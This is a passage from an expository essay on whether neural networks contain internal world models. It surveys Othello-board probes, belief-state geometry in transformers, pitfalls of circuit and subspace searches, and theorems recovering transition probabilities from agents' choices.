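| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Flip a disc, possible board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Flip a disc, impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Any change after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

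The impossible boards can't arise in legal play, so they weren't in the network's training data. The network's success on them is good evidence that it computes legal moves from the represented board.

But the representation isn't confined to one layer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues got their best results by changing five layers in succession, and Nanda and colleagues added their directions at all eight layers. In one example, a disc flipped at the fifth layer returned to its old colour at the sixth, presumably because later layers also use information from before the change. So the candidate part is a set of directions repeated across layers.

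It doesn't explain everything the network does, either. In the second half of a game, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. The low error rate after move 30 shows that the board still matters then, but Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

According to Chawla and colleagues, other researchers have replicated the Othello result across architectures and training methods, including in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Chawla and colleagues trained each of their networks on ordinary Othello and one of several variants. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The board directions for this variant matched those for ordinary Othello only moderately well, but the ordinary Othello directions could alter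 the network's predictions in the variant almost as well as the variant's own directions. Where the rules of two games conflict, the network has to distinguish between them. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small mechanism in the middle layers. Steering it changed which rules the network followed, while a matched control did not.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello the moves determine the exact board, but often the data leave a predictor uncertain about the underlying state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from random processes whose states are not directly observable. The best possible predictor of such a sequence tracks the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. These probabilities are its belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule after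 each symbol.

One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all the beliefs that sequences of letters can lead to form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this pattern in the final layer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Using a linear map, they found it in a two-dimensional subspace of the 64 dimensions. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again, it placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

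A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the belief from the letters alone, but a transformer can predict well without making the belief linearly readable. Shai, Marzen and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly solves one of their prediction tasks and has no linear representation of the beliefs. The linear fractal is therefore a result of training that good prediction alone does not guarantee.

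The hand-built transformer solves a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Knowing the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Two different beliefs can therefore give the same prediction for the next bit. In the transformers that learned RRXOR from data, the researchers could linearly read the 36 possible beliefs only from all the layers joined together, not from the final layer or any other single layer.

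Distances between the represented beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. Distances between next-bit predictions gave an R² of only 0.31, so the representation includes information that the next prediction doesn't need. The fit improved as the transformer learned to predict better, while the number of coordinates stayed the same. This suggests that the close fit was not just a result of joining layers, which gives a linear probe more coordinates to use.

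Even for Mess3, the result depends on where in the network one looks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found two fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. The one in the final layer matches the beliefs, but the one just after the attention step has a markedly different shape. Someone who examined only the earlier location could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the beliefs.

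A network can also divide its beliefs among several subspaces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens, without telling the network there were five. Each process has a three-dimensional state, and a belief about it needs two dimensions because probabilities must add to 1. A joint belief about all five would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate ones need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that a joint belief would have required. Each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. When the processes were not quite independent, the network still began with separate beliefs and later added dimensions for the links between them.

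*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that influence each other. Linear probes recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. In this case, one layer contains several parts that each model something different, and these parts need not correspond to sets of neurons.

The evidence is weaker for more realistic data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text controlled by a hidden variable with eight states. The best single layer gave an R² of only 0.49. The probe's most likely state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the best possible observer. A control model that had seen the same eight states, but not the circular order linking them, could also guess the current state fairly well after enough text from it. Guessing the current state correctly therefore does not show that a model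 represents how the states follow one another.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave existing language models sequences from 40 hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well, and clearly better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. Yet the models' outputs matched those of a simpler predictor that uses only the last few symbols. A layer may therefore contain a belief that has little effect on what the model does.

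### How a free search makes the test vacuous again

We learned something about the network from the parts these experiments found. But if researchers may search every region and use any map, they will always find something. If a useless region has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 out of 1,000 such regions will pass.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves an extreme version of this. For any target network with bounded weights, a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. We get the subnetwork by deleting connections, without any training. If the target network has a good model of its environment, the random network "contains" one too. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) shows that the random network need only be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor.

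We can approximate each weight of the target by a sum of random numbers. Given 0.62, 0.44, 0.17, −0.35 and −0.81, we can get close to 0.7 by keeping 0.62, 0.44 and −0.35, which add up to 0.71. Twenty numbers have over a million subsets. All the information about the target is in the choice of which numbers to keep, just as an unrestricted probe or causal map can contain the answer it is supposed to find.

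This theorem is less damaging to experiments like the Othello ones. The subnetwork behaves like the target only after we delete the other connections, so the intact random network doesn't. Finding the subnetwork can also be computationally very hard. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Giroire and Mallmann-Trenn, 2024) points out that earlier results of this kind didn't guarantee the subnetwork's size, so it need not be a small part of the network.

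Ordinary searches have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour without errors, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed a causal test perfectly, and the same algorithm could match several subspaces. Finding a subspace that passes a causal test therefore doesn't imply that the network uses only that subspace.

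In the Othello work, Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" after earlier linear probes had failed. This was also a search, though over a few options with a clear rationale. The result is convincing because the new directions then predicted the effects of interventions, which the choice of labels did not guarantee.

### Safeguards against a lucky find

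The simplest protection is to fix the region, the map and the expected result before looking. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues derived the number of dimensions and the perpendicular subspaces from the training data's structure, so the result could have contradicted their prediction. Joining all the layers for RRXOR is less protected, because the theory explains why the final layer might lose some distinctions but doesn't predict which layers will keep them.

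If a search is unavoidable, we can run the same search on something that contains no learned model. Chawla and colleagues did this when they compared the board directions for ordinary Othello with those for a version that scrambles the names of the squares. The two sets had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible, the similarity was 0.98. Fitting a rotation to random directions gave 0.68, so chance and a flexible fit could have produced most of the 0.98, but the result is informative because it exceeds that baseline.

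Untrained networks are useful for the same reason. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into rarely active features. In many settings, features from trained and random networks scored similarly on standard measures of how well they reconstruct the activations and how easy they are to explain. High scores alone therefore don't show that a search has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

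Interventions also need to be tested on new cases, as with the impossible Othello boards. Another example is the scrambled game, where Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation of the activations on training sequences and applied it to new ones. When they rotated any layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves for the scrambled game almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did much worse than random guessing. A rotation that fitted only accidents of the training sequences would not have worked on new games.

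Finally, removing the candidate part should damage the behaviour more than removing a similar part of the same size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrained language models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, cutting all the circuit's connections reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. This is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on the circuit. But in five of the seven cases where every subset of the circuit could be checked, a smaller subset worked as well, so the circuit often included unnecessary connections.

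Many circuits do less well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits and found that removing one did not always do more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. The result also depends on how the circuit is removed. Researchers often set activations to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and may not be neutral for the network. They can also replace an activation with its average or with the activation from a different input. In *Circuit Condensation*, some circuits found using activations from a different input scored 0.00 when the researchers used averages instead.

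Superposition makes the effects of removing a direction harder to interpret. In the security system, erasing the fire direction also weakened the flood and burglary readings, so a weaker flood reading wouldn't show that the fire direction represents floods. A good control would remove a different direction that overlaps with the other features about as much as the candidate does. It would also test other behaviours to check that the damage is specific.

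### Networks with no small part

In some networks, the smallest part that contains the model may be nearly the whole network. *Circuit Condensation* provides some support for this. In models without the special retraining, the circuits that still worked under other methods of removal generally kept most of the network. This could mean that the behaviour uses most of the network, or that removing many connections at once disrupts whatever remains, however well the researchers chose the circuit.

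*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared 75 circuits for one task across five language models and found that each model's circuits shared a core of connections. On its own, this core achieved 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest, though it always did far better than random sets of connections of the same size. Larger models may therefore spread a behaviour more widely, or depend more on connections that vary with the input. Other evidence suggests that the relevant part can be compact. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, two of the published circuits reproduced their model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model.

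A version of the toy controller shows how easily we could mistake a small part for a large one. In this version, four registers replace the counter. Three start with random values from 0 to 3, and the fourth starts with whatever value makes the total equal d (mod 4). From then on, one register goes up by one at each step, and the controller outputs minus the total (mod 4).

Together, the four registers carry 2 bits about d, but any three carry 0 bits because the missing one could have any value. The total is a single direction in the four-dimensional space of the registers, the one that weights them equally. By that measure, the model occupies one dimension out of four. A researcher who tested only sets of registers would conclude that the model needs the entire memory.

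To show that a model fills most of a network, researchers would have to search subspaces as well as neurons, including subspaces that extend across layers. As they keep a larger region and remove the rest, the behaviour should return only when the region is almost complete. This should hold under several methods of removal, and the best region of each smaller size should do no better than a random one. The same search should also find a small model deliberately planted in a network, since otherwise a failure to find one may only mean that the search was weak. The region must exclude the input, which carries the information regardless of what the network has learned.

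## What a whole network's behaviour can establish

We have to exclude the input when we look for a model inside a network, but some claims about the whole network, input included, are still informative because a network can fail to satisfy them. For example, we may be able to show that a network lacks the information it would need for good control. We can also study its behaviour across many inputs or goals, which depends on its weights and therefore on what it has learned.

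### Ruling out good control

Rearranging the earlier inequality for a regulator's whole state X and the environment's state S gives

H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(X;S) − log₂ k,

where H(Z) is the uncertainty in the outcome and k is the largest number of environment states that lead to the same outcome under any one action. If the whole state carries too little information, the outcome has to remain uncertain.

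Suppose the sensor in the toy problem shows only whether the disturbance d is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the controller has no memory. The controller's whole state then carries at most 1 of the 2 available bits. Here k = 1, so H(Z) is at least 1 bit, and neither training nor extra layers can hold Z at 0. The coarse controller reaches this 1-bit minimum.

We can apply this test by examining only the sensor, because the network's whole state carries exactly as much information about d as the input does. Finding no information about d in the input is better evidence of its absence from the network than a failed probe, since the network might hold the information in a form the probe can't read. For a recurrent network, we have to count all the readings so far. Two successive readings identify d here, so the test no longer rules anything out.

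Passing the test doesn't guarantee good control. Suppose the sensor gives the exact value of d half the time and is blank otherwise. It carries 1 bit on average, so the inequality allows H(Z) to be as low as 1 bit. But the best controller without memory can only reduce H(Z) to about 1.55 bits. This is because Z is equally likely to take any of its four values when the sensor is blank. The test is also useless when k is large, as on the golf green where every putt went in.

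Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask a similar question about an environment's laws instead of its present state. They consider an environment with n states and m actions. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and they assume that every possible set of these probabilities is equally likely beforehand. A policy chooses one action for each state, so there are mⁿ policies.

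The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Each state has a reward, and these rewards are not all equal. Almost every environment then has exactly one optimal policy. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. For example, four states and four actions give 256 policies, and so 8 bits.

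The result also limits what small controllers can do. A controller with only 32 possible settings can implement at most 32 of the 256 policies, so it can be optimal in at most one-eighth of the environments. But 8 bits is very little information about an environment with 48 independent transition probabilities, and we learn those 8 bits only if we know that the policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues point out that they make no claim about the form of any internal model.

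Training can't change how much information a network's whole state carries about the world, but it can change the network's policy, which is how it would respond to each possible input.

### Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices

An agent's policy reveals much more if the agent can pursue many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can estimate an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any agent that is good enough at long enough tasks. The conference version is *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

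They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random. Its input is a goal and the history so far.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. We can combine goals in sequence, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or as alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

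For example, suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability p, which we don't know. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open at most r times.
- Turn right first, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open more than r times.

The robot's first turn shows which alternative it is pursuing. If p is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

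| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at r = 3. This happens only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so we have estimated p without seeing anyone push the door. With 100 pushes and the same p, the range would narrow to about 0.296 to 0.306.

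An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 40%, it could turn left at r = 2, because 38.3% is more than 60% of 61.7%. But it has to turn left at r = 3, because 35.0% is less than 60% of 65.0%.

For a transition with true probability P and estimate P̂, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives this limit when P = 0.3.

| Maximum depth n | Error if δ = 0 | Error if δ = 0.5 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
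|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.092 | 0.130 | 0.290 |
| 501 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.092 |
| 5,001 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.029 |

Even an agent that usually fails will reveal P accurately if the goals are deep enough. With thousands of pushes, one of the alternatives is almost certain to fail unless r is very close to the expected number of openings. An agent that chose that alternative would exceed even a 90% failure rate.

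Rare transitions are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 501 is about 0.002, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or competence may not need to learn about such transitions.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals needn't learn any transition probabilities. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, an agent that wants it open at the next step should push, whether the chances are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Similarly, the look-up controller in the toy problem only has to make Z = 0 now, so the same table works in whatever order the disturbances come, and its actions don't reveal which disturbance value follows which.

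Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

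*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 50%. The proof needs this condition because an agent could decide between left and right by tossing a coin. Its average chance of success would always be 50%, which is at least half the best possible chance, but nothing about p could be inferred from its choices.

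Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A door can open three times out of ten in 120 different orders, and the original proof counts each order as a separate alternative. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that each goal needs to offer only two sequences, such as the door opening twice in a row or staying shut five times in a row.

### Whether the model is inside the agent

Applied to a whole network, these theorems give a claim that can be false. An untrained network will generally make the wrong choices, and the procedure will then return the wrong probabilities. But it is less clear that a network that makes the right choices contains a model.

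There is a good argument that the network's weights contain information about the transition probabilities, unless the input states them, as a prompt might. The network's choices depend only on its input and weights. The procedure couldn't have supplied the information, because it is the same for every agent and environment and, unlike a probe or an alignment map, has no parameters to fit.

The opposing argument is that the network need never calculate a transition probability, because the robot only has to turn the right way for each value of r. An outsider gets the estimate of p by asking about every r and finding where the answer changes. A table listing the correct turn for each question would pass, but many people would deny that it has a model, as Li and colleagues did with the program that looks up tic-tac-toe positions. Richens and colleagues themselves say their theorem proves that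 a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The extended theorem covers environments in which the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. In Cifuentes's example of such an environment, an optimal agent can choose its first action correctly and then move at random. Only the first action depends on the transition probability, and the agent may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment if its goals concerned what it observes instead of the hidden states. Rewarding speed might also break the result, because moving at random is slow.

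However, the most compact way to store the table of answers is to store a model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. If we ask 51 questions about each, the table of first moves has 102,000 entries. But each group of 51 answers is "right" up to some value of r and "left" from then on, so we can replace the whole group with the value at which the answer changes. Dividing that value by the number of tries gives approximately the transition probability.

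This doesn't settle what a trained network does, because the theorem doesn't require the network to keep only the information it needs. Kalburge and Lengyel's networks, for instance, kept much more information about their inputs than they needed. The theorem establishes that the weights carry information about the environment's rules and that the network's choices depend on that information. We still have to look inside the network to find out whether any internal variable represents a transition probability.

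### Agents that do well on average

A guarantee that covers every goal is hard to verify, and real agents rarely meet one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires competence only on average over a distribution of tasks, and allows the agent to miss that standard with some probability. Because this requirement is weaker, it derives only a partial world model.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also uses average performance, and allows agents to choose at random. The proofs treat each task as a bet between two outcomes, only one of which can happen. Let the likelier outcome have probability ½ + m, and let w be the probability that the agent bets on the other one. The best possible chance of winning is ½ + m, and betting wrongly reduces the agent's chance by 2mw. Its regret, the fraction of the best possible chance that it loses, is therefore

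δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the likelier outcome has a probability of 80%, m is 0.3 and δ = 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 on this bet therefore chooses the wrong side 4% of the time. Low regret limits how often an agent can choose the wrong side when one outcome is much likelier than the other, but not when the two are almost equally likely.

When the agent can see the state, the bets are like those about the door. Nayebi averages the regret over all the transitions and all the values of r, and calls the result δ̄. If each bet involves n tries, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

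t/√n + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks as 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)], and we may choose any γ between 0 and ½. With γ = 0.3, c is 0.75 and t is 2. If δ̄ = 0.03 and n = 10,000, the first two terms are 0.02 and 0.04, which gives an average error of at most about 0.06.

More tries reduce only the 0.02. For a fixed average regret, the guarantee can't become arbitrarily accurate. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the limit on error falls to zero as depth increases, for any failure rate below 100%. An agent with low average regret may have learned nothing about a few of the transitions.

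An agent can also have a low average error while knowing almost nothing about its environment. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Estimating zero for every transition therefore gives an average error of only 0.05, which is better than the 0.06 in the example. An agent that always bets that a transition will happen rarely would produce this estimate, and with 1,000 states its average regret would be at most about 0.001. Low average regret is therefore informative only if it is well below what such an agent would achieve.

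When the agent can't see the state, Nayebi uses bets about future observations, such as whether a light will come on after a certain series of actions. These theorems are useful only if the tests include enough bets with clear answers of both kinds, so that an agent that always gives the same answer does badly. An agent with low average regret must then usually bet correctly when the answer is clear.

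This still doesn't let an outsider recover the agent's predictions, because an outcome with a 60% chance calls for the same bet as one with a 90% chance. To distinguish them, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A perfect agent facing an outcome with a 73% chance prefers the outcome to seven of them, which gives an estimate of 70%. For K lotteries and average regret δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.15.

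### What low regret requires of memory

Nayebi also derives a result about the agent's memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but require opposite bets. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way, so it does badly after at least one.

The toy problem provides an example if the sensor shows only whether d is low or high. After "high, low", d is 0 and the next reading will be low. After "low, low", d is 1 and the next reading will be high. The latest reading is "low" in both cases, so a network that uses only that reading has an average regret of 50% over the two histories, however it bets. A network that does better must carry over something that distinguishes the two histories.

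In general, suppose that for a fraction q of the pairs of histories and tests, the memory is the same after both histories and the right answers are opposite, each with probability at least ½ + γ. Then the average regret is at least qc/2, with c defined as before. Unlike Wentworth's memory theorem, this bound doesn't require optimal play.

A network that bets differently when its latest input is the same gives better evidence of something inside it than the recovery of transition probabilities does. An outsider's calculation can't explain the different bets, so the network's state must differ. But that difference could be a verbatim record of the earlier inputs, which needn't look like a belief or a probability.

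The theorem shows that a recurrent network's hidden state retains the distinction. It doesn't show that training a transformer has produced a summary of the past, because the input text itself counts as a memory by Nayebi's definition.

The tasks determine which distinctions an agent must remember, and Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Two agents that succeed at the same tasks need not have equivalent memories, unless both discard every distinction that the tests don't require.

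Some of the paper's descriptions go further than its theorems. For example, Nayebi compares variables that track changing task conditions to "functional primitives of emotion". The corresponding result requires only that the memory distinguish two conditions when the right bet differs between them.

### Successful networks with the wrong map

The theorems describe what sufficiently competent agents must have learned, but ordinary measures of success can be too weak to establish that competence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal unless that column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the program can pick a legal move in more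 than 99% of positions.

A network that predicted exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence would have recovered the rules of the game. Being right 99% of the time isn't nearly as informative, because two positions may allow the same next move and differ only many moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same position, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
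- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different positions, the network should accept the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

The random program passes the compression test because it accepts everything, but it never finds a continuation that distinguishes two positions.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But their continuations didn't fit a coherent map. When the researchers reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. These tests are not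 vacuous for successful networks, because some networks that choose valid turns almost every time fail them.

The results are consistent with the theorems about competent agents. A missing or imaginary street causes an error only on routes that would use it, so a network can do very well on ordinary journeys without the map it would need for every detour. The networks tested were transformers trained for a single task, so we can't infer from their failures how today's much larger models would do.

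In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network uses the supposed model when it learns something new. They give each state of the world an output, such as a random label of 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few examples. Then they check its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with many sets of labels.

In the counter's task, suppose a network receives a starting value of d and a number of steps. One step from 2 and three steps from 0 both lead to 3. If the network organises its inputs by the resulting value of d, it should predict the same label for both, even if trained on only one of them. It should also often predict different labels for inputs that lead to different values. The test measures both because a network that always predicts 0 meets the first requirement but fails the second.

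For orbital mechanics, where the states are continuous, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets moving around a sun. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen, but it didn't generalise like an "oracle" that received the true physical state. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted those predictions and found a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the part of the data they examined.

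This doesn't show that the network had no model. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry without Newton's account of the forces that cause them, so predicting orbits doesn't require representing force. The test assesses one proposed model at a time, and a network that fails it may have learned a different one. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the result depends on how the network learns as well as on what it had already learned. The test is still useful in practice, because networks that did better on it also did better when fine-tuned for other tasks that depended on the same states.

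*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the forces didn't emerge. It notes that they failed to emerge even with a transformer the size of GPT-2 and as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of examples alone is unlikely to explain the failure. As its subtitle indicates, the paper looks at how inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a network generalises from limited data, guide the world models that transformers learn.

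Two studies of Othello networks seem at first to conflict. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. Matching their internal features to the layout without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate. But Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks generalise to new tasks according to which moves are legal, rather than the board itself. They tend to treat two different boards alike if both allow the same next moves.

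Both findings can be true, because a network may represent the board in some of its layers and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task.
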